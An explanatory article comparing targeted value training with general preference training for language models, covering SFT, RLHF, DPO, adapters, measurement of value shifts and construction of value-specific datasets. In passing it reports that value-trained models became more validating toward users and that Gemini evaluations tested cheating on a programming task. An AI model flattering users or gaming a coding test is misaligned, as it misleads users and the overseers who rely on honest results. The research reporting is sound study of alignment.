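# Training Language Models Toward Chosen Values: Precision, Cost and Side Effects Compared with General Preference Training

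## What is the difference between training toward a named value and training on general preferences?

In pretraining, developers adjust a large language model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) until it predicts the next fragment of text well across a vast collection of documents. The resulting model can continue a passage, but it does not reliably answer questions, decline dangerous requests or admit ignorance. Developers therefore add a second phase, post-training, in which they use much smaller sets of examples to shape how the model responds. They do most of their deliberate work on the model's values in this phase.

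Targeted value training uses data or an objective designed to strengthen or weaken one named value, such as honesty or security, or to match a set profile of values. General preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, labelled to show which one a judge preferred overall. It doesn't single out any value, so the model learns whatever values the judges' choices happen to favour. Most of the direct evidence comparing the two comes from open models (those whose parameters anyone can download) with at most about 32 billion parameters.

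### How post-training works

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) is the simplest method. The developer collects prompts, pairs each with a response worth imitating, and adjusts the model's parameters to make those responses more probable. The dataset includes no examples of responses to avoid. SFT minimises the average of $-\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$, where $x$ is a prompt, $y$ is the example response and $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the probability that a model with parameters $\theta$ assigns to that response.

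People often find it easier to compare two responses than to write a good demonstration, and reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) makes use of this. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) used RLHF to turn OpenAI's GPT-3 into InstructGPT. They first fine-tuned GPT-3 on demonstrations for about 13,000 prompts. Their labelers then ranked alternative outputs for 33,000 prompts, and the researchers used the rankings to train a second network, called a reward model, to predict how much the labelers would like a given response. Finally, they used a reinforcement learning algorithm, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), to adjust the language model so that its responses would get high scores from the reward model. Labelers preferred the outputs of a 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to those of the original 175-billion-parameter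 GPT-3. The researchers said that the procedure captured the stated preferences of a specific group, mostly the labelers and themselves, rather than human values more broadly.

The judge can be a language model instead of a person. For *Jais 2* (2026), a family of Arabic-centred open models, the developers gathered over 200,000 preference pairs and had a frontier language model criticise the outputs and supply the preferred response. They sorted the pairs by kind of task (general conversation, Arabic, mathematics and instruction following) rather than by value.

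All these methods can train either every parameter in a model or only a small set of added parameters, usually a low-rank adapter (LoRA). The developer freezes a large weight matrix $W_0$ and learns a correction $\Delta W = BA$, the product of two thin matrices. For a matrix with $n_{\text{in}}$ inputs and $n_{\text{out}}$ outputs, an adapter of rank $r$ has $r(n_{\text{in}} + n_{\text{out}})$ trainable numbers, compared with $n_{\text{in}} n_{\text{out}}$ in the full matrix (*Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models*, 2023). With 4,096 inputs, 4,096 outputs and rank 8, the adapter has 65,536 numbers instead of nearly 17 million. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reported that adapting GPT-3 this way took up to 10,000 times fewer trainable parameters and a third of the graphics memory. Adapters suit value training because a researcher can keep one base model and attach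 a different adapter for each value, as Poole and Jahanbakhsh did in *Personalized Alignment of Language Models with Human Value Profiles* (2026).

### Direct preference optimisation

RLHF needs a separate reward model and an often unstable round of reinforcement learning. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues, 2023) introduced DPO, which avoids both by training the language model directly on preference pairs.

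The derivation starts from the goal of RLHF, which is to find the model that maximises average reward minus a penalty for moving away from a frozen reference model, usually the SFT version. A number $\beta$ multiplies the penalty. This problem has an exact solution: the best model takes each response's probability under the reference model, multiplies it by $\exp(r(x,y)/\beta)$, where $r$ is the reward, and rescales so that the probabilities sum to one. Solving that equation for the reward gives

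$$r(x,y) = \beta \log \frac{\pi(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the rescaling factor and depends only on the prompt. The Bradley–Terry model, a standard statistical model of comparisons, puts the probability that a judge prefers one response to another at $\sigma$ of the difference between their rewards. Here $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. Both responses answer the same prompt, so $Z(x)$ cancels when one reward is subtracted from the other, and the reward model drops out. What remains is the DPO loss:

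$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}} \left[ \log \sigma \left( \beta \log \frac{\rho(y_w)}{\rho(y_l)} \right) \right], \qquad \rho(y) = \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)}$$

Each item in the dataset $\mathcal{D}$ has a prompt $x$, a chosen response $y_w$ (the winner) and a rejected response $y_l$ (the loser), and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over these items. $\pi_\theta$ is the model in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is the frozen reference, so the ratio $\rho(y)$ is the factor by which training has changed the probability of a response $y$. Each training step pushes the probability of the chosen response up and that of the rejected one down, with the most weight on pairs that the model still orders wrongly.

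The lower $\beta$ is, the further training can move the model from the reference. Suppose training has doubled the probability of the chosen response and halved that of the rejected one, so that the odds between them have changed by a factor of four. With $\beta = 1$, the value of $\sigma$ in the loss is already 0.8, and the pair has little further effect on training. With $\beta = 0.1$, it is only about 0.53, barely above its starting value of 0.5, and the odds would have to change by a factor of about a million for it to reach 0.8.

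Measurements mostly agree with the derivation, in which a larger $\beta$ holds the model nearer to the reference. Arora, Schluter and colleagues (2026), in *How Value Induction Reshapes LLM Behaviour*, trained eight open models of 8 to 13 billion parameters toward 15 values, one at a time, and prompted each trained model to show its value. Honesty appeared in 59% of responses at $\beta = 0.01$, in 25% at 0.1 and in 16% at 0.9. *Value Drifts* (Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues, 2025) reports that smaller values of $\beta$ held the model nearer to the reference in DPO, which conflicts with both the derivation and the honesty figures. The gradient of the loss has a factor of $\beta$, so a larger $\beta$ might move a model faster early in a short run, but that at most partly explains the conflict.

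DPO trains the model toward whichever response is labeled as preferred ($y_w$), whether that response is more honest, more polite or merely longer, because no term in the loss refers to a particular value.

### What counts as a model's value

To train a model toward a value, researchers need to define that value. However, *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers on value alignment, found that most do not define values and use preferences instead.

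Researchers who define values often borrow their definition from psychology. In 1992 Shalom Schwartz proposed ten basic human values: self-direction, stimulation, hedonism, achievement, power, security, conformity, tradition, benevolence and universalism. He arranged them in a circle so that neighbouring values share a motive and opposite values conflict. Openness to change (self-direction and stimulation) is opposite conservation (security, conformity and tradition), and self-enhancement (achievement and power) is opposite self-transcendence (benevolence and universalism). Hedonism sits between openness to change and self-enhancement. A later version divides the same circle into 19 values. If the circle applies to language models, training a model toward security should also move it toward conformity and away from stimulation, even though neither was a training target.

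Schwartz's questionnaires ask people to rate how much a described person is like them, on a scale from 1 to 6. Poole and Jahanbakhsh score each answer relative to the respondent's own average, because the theory concerns priorities among values, not how highly someone rates them overall. In *From Value Conditioning to Behavioral Shift*, Nie, Mai and colleagues (2025) wrote 594 similar descriptions across the ten values and asked models to rate them.

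Arora and colleagues argue that such surveys suit chatbots poorly, because a question about whether one wants "to be spoiled" presumes an agent with coherent preferences about the world. They define values as behavioural traits that show in a model's responses, such as honesty, empathy or curiosity, and have a second language model read each response and list its traits. This is closer to measuring what users encounter, but the results depend on the second model's judgement. When three people checked samples it had labelled, at least one of them saw the trait in 99% of the samples for violence and 84% for honesty, but only 38% for empathy. The researchers suggest that people expect empathy from every chatbot and mark it only when a response is unusually empathetic.

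Two other definitions are also based on a model's responses. Bhatia and colleagues record whether a model's answers on topics such as immigration are supportive, opposed or neutral. In *Predicting Alignment Generalization with Value Representations*, Liu, Bhatia and colleagues (2026) build scenarios in which two values would lead to different actions and record which action the model takes.

These definitions can lead to different conclusions about the same model. Nie and colleagues trained three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters to rate conformity as unimportant, and their ratings of it fell. But when the same models judged everyday disputes from a Reddit forum, their judgments did not move in the expected direction.

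Survey ratings and behavioural traits both describe a model's outputs, and neither shows whether the model holds values. Ashkinaze, Shen and colleagues (2025) built the Deep Value Benchmark to test the narrower question of whether a model has learned a value or only the surface preferences that accompany it in the data. Even a clear answer would only describe how the model's behaviour generalises. Calling a model "more honest" after training is shorthand for saying that its responses have changed.

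### The data and the algorithm are separate choices

A developer chooses the training examples and the algorithm separately. Training on value-specific examples is targeted whether the algorithm is DPO or SFT, and either algorithm can also be used on general examples. Arora and colleagues built their honesty data from four public datasets of general preferences. They kept the pairs in which exactly one response showed honesty, and swapped the labels when that response was the rejected one. The table gives an example of each combination of data and algorithm.

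| Algorithm | Value-specific data | General data |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | Nie and colleagues: survey answers with one value's ratings set to the minimum | Bhatia and colleagues: everyday chatbot conversations |
| DPO | Arora and colleagues: pairs selected for one trait | *Jais 2*: mixed pairs ranked by overall quality |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | Bhatia and colleagues: pairs with opposite stances on a topic | Ouyang and colleagues: labelers' overall rankings |

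Confusing the training target with the training algorithm matters most when reading comparisons of SFT with DPO. In the Reddit test, Nie and colleagues found that SFT shifted models in the intended direction by 5 to 19 percentage points on average, while DPO stayed between −4 and +1. Both methods were aimed at the same values, with DPO's preference order reversed for the value the researchers wanted to lower, so the result doesn't show whether targeting a value works better than training on general preferences. It also doesn't isolate the effect of the algorithm, because SFT learned from numerical ratings and DPO from pairs of written statements. In *Geometry of Values* (2026), where small Llama models learned to put one value ahead of another, DPO scored only slightly below SFT.

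Testing the effect of targeting requires keeping the algorithm the same and changing the data, as Bhatia and colleagues did. DPO on UltraFeedback, a widely used general dataset, raised the probability of a response in favour of immigration by 0.02. When the chosen response in each pair supported immigration and the rejected one opposed it, DPO raised that probability by 0.53 in a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. The algorithm also mattered, since PPO on the same stance pairs produced no change.

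Other experiments vary the algorithm within targeted training. Liu and colleagues trained four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters toward each of 49 values, once with DPO and once with SFT. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, varied both the training data and the algorithm. They mixed the survey opinions of two demographic groups in eleven proportions and trained models on each mixture using five sequences of SFT, DPO and a reinforcement learning method, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO). In models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, every sequence exaggerated the imbalance in the data on questions that the training had covered, and sequences ending in GRPO did so least.

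### Three measures

Comparing methods requires three measurements. On-target gain is how far the training moves the target value in the intended direction. Off-target shift is any change in a value or habit the training was not meant to change. Capability loss is the decline in reasoning, knowledge or other general ability, which Ouyang and colleagues and many later researchers have called an alignment tax.

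Nie and colleagues measured all three. In Qwen3 8B, an open model, ratings of the target value fell by 2.57 points on the six-point scale, while ratings of the other values moved by 0.18 on average. They also ran MMLU, which has multiple-choice questions across many academic subjects, and GSM8K, which has school mathematics problems, and found no catastrophic loss, though this doesn't rule out a small one. For the Reddit test, they compared each value-trained model with a baseline-tuned control, a model trained the same way on the same prompts but with its original answers left unchanged. Without such a control, a side effect of fine-tuning in general can be mistaken for an effect of training toward the value.

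A good result on one measure does not guarantee a good result on another. *Value Alignment Tax* (2026), a study of four language models, found that interventions with similar gains on the target value could affect other values very differently. The models that Arora and colleagues trained kept almost the same MMLU and GSM8K scores, but they became more validating toward users whichever value they were trained toward. Studies are also hard to compare because some report gains in rating points, others as the share of responses that show a trait, and others as a probability, and a gain in one unit does not convert into another.

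An invented example shows how the measures can diverge. A developer tries two methods of making a model more honest. The figures are made-up scores out of 100.

| Invented scores | Before training | Method A | Method B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest responses | 60 | 85 | 72 |
| Empathetic responses | 70 | 48 | 69 |
| Mathematics problems solved | 80 | 79 | 74 |

Method A improves the target value by 25 points and reduces capability by 1, while Method B improves the target value by 12 points and reduces capability by 6. Method A also lowers empathy, which was not a training target, by 22 points, compared with 1 point for Method B. The developer of a mathematics tutor would probably pick A. For a service that talks to bereaved families, B looks safer, even though it improves honesty less and harms mathematics more.

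## What does general preference training do to a model's values?

In the open models that researchers have followed most closely, general preference training changed political and moral stances much less than the supervised fine-tuning before it. Bhatia and colleagues found this in *Value Drifts* by saving copies of their models throughout post-training and asking each copy the same questions. They started from four base models, Llama 3 (3 and 8 billion parameters) and Qwen3 (4 and 8 billion), and trained every parameter rather than an adapter.

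### Measuring how far and how fast a stance moves

The questions came from PRISM, a collection of 8,100 prompts that people in 75 countries wrote for chatbots. The researchers used GPT-4o to reword the prompts as questions and filter out the purely factual ones, then kept 50 questions on each of 11 topics, including abortion, immigration, climate action and the death penalty. One question is whether "we should close the gates and stop immigration".

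Each model answered every question five times. GPT-4o classified each answer as supporting, opposing or neutral toward the topic. The researchers used the probability it gave each label, not only its top choice. Averaging these probabilities over all answers to a topic's questions gives three numbers that sum to one. As a check, Gemini 2.5 Pro classified 25,000 answers and agreed with GPT-4o on 93% of them.

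Write $v_t(s)$ for the average probability of stance $s$ in the copy saved at step $t$. For a stage of training that runs from step $t$ to step $t'$, the two measures are

$$M_s = v_{t'}(s) - v_t(s), \qquad \eta_s = \frac{\text{steps until } v(s) \text{ is near its extreme}}{\text{all steps in the stage}}$$

Drift magnitude is the change in a stance's probability over a training stage. Drift time is the fraction of the stage's steps taken for that probability to come within the 95% confidence interval of its highest or lowest value during the stage. For example, if the probability of a neutral answer rises from 0.30 to 0.70, and is already close to 0.70 after 600 of 6,000 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.40 and the drift time is 0.1.

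### Supervised fine-tuning sets most of the stances

For SFT the researchers used two public datasets, neither built to teach values. WildChat supplied about 256,000 training examples from real conversations between users and GPT-3.5. Alpaca supplied about 47,000 instructions and responses, which text-davinci-003, an older OpenAI model, generated from 175 human-written examples.

Training on WildChat made all four models more neutral on all 11 topics. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, the probability of a neutral answer rose by 0.73 on abortion, 0.66 on economic and social policy and 0.38 on immigration, but only 0.14 on racism. Training on Alpaca had a weaker effect in a different direction. On immigration, the same Llama's probability of a neutral answer rose by only 0.01, while its probability of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. Its largest shift on any topic was a 0.25 drop in the probability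 of an answer opposing abortion.

Most of the WildChat shifts had a drift time of 0.09. The researchers saved their first copy of the model at about that point, so the stances may have moved earlier. The timing figures need some caution because the paper's appendix lists the same SFT drift times for the 3- and 8-billion-parameter Llama models for every topic, which looks like a copying error.

The models' new stances resembled those in the data. Among the training examples closest to the researchers' test questions, 72% of those from WildChat were classified as neutral and 67% of those from Alpaca as supportive. GPT-3.5 tended to answer contested questions with a disclaimer that it had no personal opinions, and a model trained to imitate it learns the disclaimer too. OpenAI had trained both GPT-3.5 and text-davinci-003 on human feedback. Some of the apparent effect of SFT is therefore probably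 an effect of that earlier preference training, passed on through the responses the new models copied.

### Why ordinary preference pairs change stances so little

The researchers then trained the fine-tuned models on two general preference datasets, UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF, using 60,908 pairs from each. They used PPO, DPO and simple preference optimisation (SimPO). SimPO needs no reference model. It scores a response by its average log-probability per token (a word or part of a word) and trains the model until the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one by a set margin.

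Stances on abortion in the 3-billion-parameter Llama hardly moved under any of the three algorithms. Bhatia and colleagues describe "minimal to no" drift across topics, which is a little too strong, because the largest shift among their UltraFeedback results for three other topics is 0.27. That is slightly more than any shift from Alpaca in the small Llama, but far below the largest shifts from WildChat.

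Their explanation is that ordinary preference pairs have a small value gap: the chosen and rejected responses express much the same values. The gradient of the DPO loss, which determines each update to the model, shows why this would matter:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\beta\, \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\left[ w \left( \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x) - \nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) \right) \right]$$

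Here $w$ is the weight, between 0 and 1, that DPO gives each pair. The update depends on the difference between two terms, one for each response. If two answers about abortion both decline to take a side but one is better organised, both terms contain the features that make a neutral answer more likely. These features largely cancel, so the model learns mostly about organisation. PPO has the same problem earlier, when its reward model is trained, because the reward model can learn only from differences between the two responses.

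The researchers classified the responses in both datasets and found only minor differences in stance between the chosen and rejected ones. Most pairs differed in length, tone or writing style. The average gap in stance could also be small if some pairs favoured one stance and others favoured the opposite, so that their signals offset one another.

### The same pairs under three algorithms

To test the explanation, Bhatia and colleagues built a dataset with a large value gap. They took 9,453 UltraFeedback and HH-RLHF prompts on their 11 topics and had Qwen2.5-72B-Instruct answer each one twice, once instructed to support a given value strongly and once to oppose it. They made one version of the dataset in which the supportive response was always the chosen one, and another with the labels swapped.

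The table gives results for Qwen3 4B after SFT on WildChat. Each figure is the change in the probability of the stance that the chosen responses expressed.

| Topic | PPO, toward support | DPO, toward support | SimPO, toward support | PPO, toward opposition | DPO, toward opposition | SimPO, toward opposition |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abortion | 0.00 | +0.85 | +0.28 | +0.01 | +0.62 | −0.01 |
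| Economic and social policy | −0.05 | +0.75 | +0.21 | +0.01 | +0.23 | −0.01 |
| Immigration | −0.04 | +0.56 | +0.07 | +0.01 | +0.16 | 0.00 |
| Climate action | +0.03 | +0.37 | +0.20 | +0.02 | +0.08 | −0.02 |
| Death penalty | 0.00 | +0.16 | 0.00 | +0.05 | +0.50 | +0.02 |

DPO changed the model's stance a lot, SimPO changed it moderately and mostly toward support, and PPO barely changed it. Bhatia and colleagues argue that DPO amplifies stances the model already leans toward after SFT and only partly instils others. The immigration row fits this, since DPO moved the stance by 0.56 toward support but only 0.16 toward opposition. In the 3-billion-parameter Llama, however, DPO moved the stance on immigration almost as far toward opposition (0.46) as toward support.

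They attribute PPO's small effect to its penalty for moving away from the SFT model, and weakening the penalty did allow larger shifts. However, PPO moved some stances by as much as 0.54 when it started from an Alpaca-trained model. For SimPO, they suggest that the training signal fades once the chosen response scores higher than the rejected one by the required margin. But changing the margin made little difference to the results, which is surprising if the margin was limiting the shifts.

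The algorithms may also have diverged partly because they used different learning rates, which set the size of each update. The researchers followed published recommendations for each algorithm, which gave DPO a learning rate of $10^{-5}$, twenty times the rate for PPO and SimPO. This difference can't explain why DPO had so little effect with UltraFeedback and so much with the synthetic pairs, because its learning rate was the same in both cases.

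That contrast is good evidence that the data matter, but the two datasets differ in topic as well as value gap. Every synthetic prompt concerns one of the 11 test topics, while UltraFeedback covers all kinds of requests. Training on the same 9,453 synthetic prompts, each paired with two responses of similar stance, would show how much of the shift comes from the value gap and how much from training only on these topics.

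The stance labels are also less reliable for some topics. Training Qwen3 4B with DPO on responses that opposed racism raised measured support for "racism" by 0.17 and measured opposition by only 0.08. The model is unlikely to have become more racist. GPT-4o probably counted some answers in favour of fighting racism as support for the topic. The figures are easier to trust for topics where support has one plain meaning, such as abortion or the death penalty.

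### Is undirected training neutral?

The people who collect preference data must decide what makes a response better. UltraFeedback combines ratings for helpfulness, honesty, instruction following and truthfulness. The judges for HH-RLHF compared responses for helpfulness and harmlessness. Both datasets therefore favour some conduct by design. The small value gap that Bhatia and colleagues measured concerns stances on contested topics. The gap could be larger for a trait such as honesty, since Arora and colleagues drew their honesty pairs from general datasets.

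A model whose values shift little during preference training is not necessarily neutral, because it keeps most of the values it learned in fine-tuning. A model fine-tuned on WildChat and then trained with DPO on UltraFeedback will mostly keep GPT-3.5's habit of declining to take sides. One fine-tuned on Alpaca instead will mostly keep a tendency to agree. In both cases the developer's choice of fine-tuning data has shaped the model's values, perhaps without the developer noticing.

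The judges that score responses also have leanings. *EVALUESTEER* (Ghate, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested six automated judges. Four were general language models prompted to choose between responses: GPT-4.1 Mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B. The other two were Skywork reward models with 8 billion parameters each.

The researchers took their values from the World Values Survey, which asks people in over 100 countries about topics such as religion, family and politics. Ten of its questions place a respondent on two scales. One runs from traditional values (religion, authority, national pride) to secular ones. The other runs from survival values, which put economic and physical security first, to self-expression values, which put quality of life and personal freedom first. GPT-4o wrote pairs of chatbot responses that leaned toward opposite answers to a question, then rewrote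 them to vary their length, reading difficulty, confidence and warmth. Because style and values varied independently, the researchers could distinguish a preference for secular answers from a preference for long ones.

When given no information about the user, all six judges tended to pick responses that gave little importance to God, national pride and respect for authority, and that put quality of life above material security. They disagreed more on abortion, homosexuality and whether one can trust other people. On average, they favoured the secular, self-expression corner of the map, which contains 29% of the roughly 94,000 survey respondents. The opposite corner contains 41%.

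Style often influenced the judges' choices more than values did. Ghate and colleagues gave the judges a description of a user's values and preferred style, then offered one response that matched the values and another that matched the style. The judges chose the style match more often, by 33 percentage points on average and by 47 for one of the Skywork models. This fits Bhatia and colleagues' finding that most pairs in the preference datasets differed in style. Even when two responses differ in values, a judge may rank them by something other than values.

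*EVALUESTEER* shows which way preference labels could push a model, but Ghate and colleagues did not train any model on the judges' choices. The responses the judges compared were synthetic and in English. On some questions, the less fitting response was only more neutral, so choosing between the two may not reflect a preference between opposed values.

The effect of a judge's leaning probably depends on the kind of training. DPO usually works from a fixed set of responses, and when both responses to a prompt are neutral, a judge that leans secular has no secular answer to choose. In reinforcement learning, the reward model scores new responses throughout training, so the effect of a slight leaning might accumulate over thousands of updates. PPO had only small effects in most of the WildChat runs, which gives little sign of such accumulation, but those runs were short and a penalty kept the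 model near its starting point.

### Do the results hold at frontier laboratories?

Bhatia and colleagues trained small models for three passes over modest public datasets. The companies that build the most capable models run reinforcement learning for far longer and on many more kinds of task, including programming and mathematics. Stances that persist through a short run of PPO might change under this longer and more varied training.

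The best public evidence at this scale comes from Google DeepMind's *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, an informal research update. The team applied Google's own SFT data to pretrained-only versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared them with the production models, which had also gone through the later stages of training. The tests covered decisions in ethical dilemmas, unsafe responses to harmful prompts, refusals of harmless ones, and cheating on a programming task. The team also looked for unwanted behaviour on 50,000 anonymised prompts from real users. The SFT-only and production models scored similarly throughout, which the researchers had not expected.

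This result agrees with *Value Drifts* about which training stage to examine, and it comes from much larger reinforcement-learning runs than Bhatia and colleagues carried out. But it comes from one company, Google DeepMind, which warns against extending it to other model families or even to later versions of Gemini. The tests measured safety behaviour, so two models with similar scores could still differ on values such as tradition or self-direction. And if the SFT data included responses from earlier Gemini models that had been through reinforcement learning, SFT could have passed on the effects of that training, much as WildChat passed on GPT-3.5's disclaimers.

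A trait that comes from SFT may still be hard to remove. Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters for Safety Properties Fail* reports that deleting examples with an undesirable property from the SFT data often works surprisingly poorly. Adding a trait seems easier, since the same team's *Synthetic Document Finetuning for Instilling Positive Traits* reports instilling chosen traits in Gemini 3 Flash with synthetic documents and conversations.

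Researchers do not yet know whether long reinforcement-learning runs change a model's broader values, or whether a reward model's secular leaning passes to the model it trains. A laboratory could test both by measuring specific values at regular points during such a run, then repeating the run with a reward model that has the opposite leaning.

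## How is training data for one value made?

The two responses in an ordinary preference pair often express similar values, so a developer who wants to change one of a model's values needs examples in which that value determines the right answer. Researchers have built such data in four ways.

| Method | Starting material | One training item | What conveys the value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Survey ratings | Short statements that express values | A statement and a rating from 1 to 6 | The rating |
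| Filtered preference pairs | Public preference datasets | A prompt, a chosen response and a rejected one | Which response is the chosen one |
| Synthetic conversations | A written definition of the value | A prompt and a response that follows the definition | The whole response |
| Target profile | A desired score for each value | A prompt, which the model answers during training | The distance between the answer's scores and the target |

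### Survey ratings

Nie and colleagues started from their 594 first-person statements describing Schwartz's ten values. They prompted a language model to write the statements in batches of ten, asking that each give a concrete habit or decision in at most 30 words. One statement for self-direction is "Having the autonomy to question and analyze information is essential for my personal growth."

They then put the statements into questionnaire templates. Each template is a slightly different wording of a request to rate, with a single number from 1 to 6, how much the statement matters to the model. Combining statements and templates gave 16,000 examples, or about 27 per statement.

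The researchers next showed each statement to the original model in every template and took its most frequent rating as the baseline. To lower a value, they changed the rating of every statement about it to 1 and left all the other statements at their baselines. To raise a value, they used 6 instead of 1. They trained a separate adapter on each version of the data.

Most of the examples therefore train the model to keep its existing ratings. Only 55 of the 594 statements concern conformity, so roughly nine in ten examples in the conformity dataset have baseline ratings. The survey method thus limits off-target shifts by design, at least in questionnaire answers. Training on baseline ratings does make the model more consistent, so one that used to vary between 4 and 5 learns to answer 5 every time. The baseline-tuned control learns the same consistency, so comparing the two models removes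 this effect.

The data give a stronger signal for lowering a value than for raising it, because the three models in the study (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen3 8B and Falcon3 7B) rated most values highly before training. If a statement has a baseline rating of 5, a new label of 1 changes the rating by four points, but a label of 6 changes it by only one. The baselines are specific to each model, so a developer has to collect them again for a new model but can reuse the statements and templates.

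For their DPO comparison, Nie and colleagues had a language model write an opposing statement for each original one. They told it not to use words such as "don't" and "never", so that it could not simply negate the original.

The survey method's main weakness is its sensitivity to wording. The researchers counted how many statements contained at least one word suggesting action, such as "choose" or "improve", and how many contained one suggesting constraint, such as "obey" or "maintain". Of the conformity statements, 74.5% had a constraint word and 20% had an action word. In the value groups other than conservation, fewer than 19% of statements had a constraint word and at least half had an action word.

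This count somewhat exaggerates the difference, because the list of constraint words includes "conformity", "tradition" and "security", which a statement about tradition can hardly avoid, however actively it is phrased. A rewriting experiment provides better evidence. GPT-4o was told to reword the conformity statements as things a person actively does, while keeping the value the same. Models trained on the new statements then shifted their judgments of Reddit disputes in the intended direction. Rewording the statements for three other values as passive states weakened their effect. Two sets of statements that a psychologist would label as the same value can therefore train a model differently.

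The held-out test set also has ten times as many examples for universalism as for hedonism, which suggests a similar imbalance in the training data.

### Filtering and flipping preference pairs

Arora and colleagues wrote no new responses. Their four public preference datasets were PKU-SafeRLHF, UltraFeedback, HelpSteer 2 and HH-RLHF.

The researchers used an open model, Mistral Instruct v0.3, to list the values expressed in each response. The prompt came from Huang and colleagues' 2025 study of conversations with Anthropic's chatbot Claude. It has no fixed list of values, so the labels are everyday words such as "clarity" or "honesty". The researchers picked 15 of these values by hand, each with at least 500 usable pairs. They included deception and violence to study the effect on safety.

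The training data for each value consisted of the pairs in which exactly one response expressed that value, with labels swapped where necessary so that this response was always labeled as preferred.

For honesty, 31,483 pairs passed the filter. The original judges had chosen the honest response in 14,286 of them and rejected it in 17,197, so about 55% of the pairs needed swapping. DPO gives every pair the same weight at the start of training, so without the swaps, the first updates would push the model slightly away from honesty if the pairs carry equally strong signals. This is an inference from the counts, and labelling errors could account for part of the 2,911-pair difference between them.

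The table gives the counts for nine of the 15 values. The last column is the share of sampled responses in which at least one of three human annotators also saw the value.

| Value | Found only in chosen response | Found only in rejected response | Share swapped | Confirmed by annotators |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Empathy | 31,157 | 35,352 | 53% | 38% |
| Honesty | 14,286 | 17,197 | 55% | 84% |
| Curiosity | 7,306 | 8,452 | 54% | 54% |
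| Fairness | 6,286 | 6,132 | 49% | 69% |
| Legality | 4,439 | 4,104 | 48% | 94% |
| Privacy | 3,173 | 3,252 | 51% | 77% |
| Discretion | 1,184 | 1,444 | 55% | 63% |
| Deception | 685 | 1,095 | 62% | 97% |
| Violence | 230 | 407 | 64% | 99% |

Across the 15 values, 48% to 64% of pairs are swapped. This means that the pairs for and against a trait largely offset one another in the original data. Filtering alone would not fix this, so swapping is needed to make all the pairs point the same way.

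Swapping a pair has the side effect of teaching the model to prefer a response that the original judges considered worse overall, perhaps because it was less helpful or less well written. With about half of the pairs swapped, most of these differences in quality should cancel, much as differences in the value did before the swapping. But for honesty, the response that the judges liked less wins in slightly more than half of the pairs.

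Dataset sizes also vary about a hundredfold, from 637 pairs for violence to 66,509 for empathy. (The paper's text gives over 150,000 examples for curiosity, but its table lists 15,758, which is more plausible.) A comparison between two values trained this way is therefore partly a comparison of dataset sizes.

### How reliable are the labels?

The labelling model is the weak point of the filtering method. To check its labels, Arora and colleagues sampled 100 responses from each value's dataset. Annotators saw each response with four possible values (the target and three distractors) and could select any number of them, including none. On average, at least one annotator selected the target for about 77% of the responses.

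That is a lenient standard, since one vote out of three counts as agreement. The researchers also calculated a stricter figure from the values all three annotators agreed on, and it was about 77% too. But this figure leaves out every response for which the annotators had no label in common. In 46% of the examples, they disagreed about whether any value was present.

Empathy had the lowest score and the largest dataset. Curiosity had the second-lowest score because annotators often confused it with engagement. Both can show up as a follow-up question, so training a model toward curiosity with these pairs may train it to keep the conversation going.

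Two larger language models checked every response in the datasets. Llama 3.3 70B found the target value in 81% of responses, and Mistral Small 24B found it in 72%. They selected about five of the 16 options for each response, and picking that many at random would include the target 29% of the time. The datasets therefore clearly contain the values, though less cleanly than a reader might infer from the 81% alone.

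All of these checks covered only the winning response. A useful pair also needs a losing response that lacks the value, and mislabeling that response does as much damage. If Mistral Instruct fails to detect the honesty in one of two honest answers, the pair enters the dataset and trains the model on whatever other differences the answers have.

The researchers also used Mistral Instruct to measure how often the trained models expressed each value. If Mistral Instruct misclassifies polite disclaimers as honesty, it will select them for the training data and later count them as successes. It would be safer to have a different model or a group of people judge the result.

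Liu and colleagues built a similar dataset with some of these problems in mind. They searched six preference datasets and kept pairs in which one response was clearly closer to the target value than the other. This method can keep pairs where both responses show some honesty but one shows much more, which the exactly-one rule would exclude. Each value received 4,000 pairs, and no pair was used for more than one value. In Arora and colleagues' data, by contrast, a single pair can count toward both honesty and fairness, which would tend to make models trained on the two values look alike.

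To keep the training sets equal in size, Liu and colleagues had to drop 17 of their original 66 values because the public datasets contained too few suitable pairs for them. Filtering can only find values that people or models have already expressed in the data.

### Synthetic conversations from a definition

A developer can avoid that limit by generating the examples. Liu and colleagues did this for all 66 values. They took the values from Anthropic's constitution, a document that describes how Claude should behave. Other researchers had already divided the constitution into 211 principles.

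The researchers first shortened the list of 211 principles. They used an OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to check that each principle described one coherent trait, that the trait could be seen in a single exchange, and that a model could write a response showing the opposite. Only 106 principles passed. The researchers then removed seven by hand, four because they were too specific to Anthropic or Claude and three because opposing examples were too hard to generate. They merged near-duplicates, which left 66.

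GPT-5.6 Luna then condensed each principle into a phrase of 10 to 25 words, which is the specification for the value. One sample phrase in its instructions rules out white lies, including those that make people feel good.

The conversations themselves took three steps:

1. Generate 5,000 prompts in which the value is relevant, drawn from suitable domains.
2. Generate a response to each prompt while steering the model toward the value.
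3. Discard the responses that do not follow the value.

The remaining prompts and responses form an SFT dataset. Each value has 5,000 prompts before the final filter (330,000 across all 66 values), so the training sets may be smaller.

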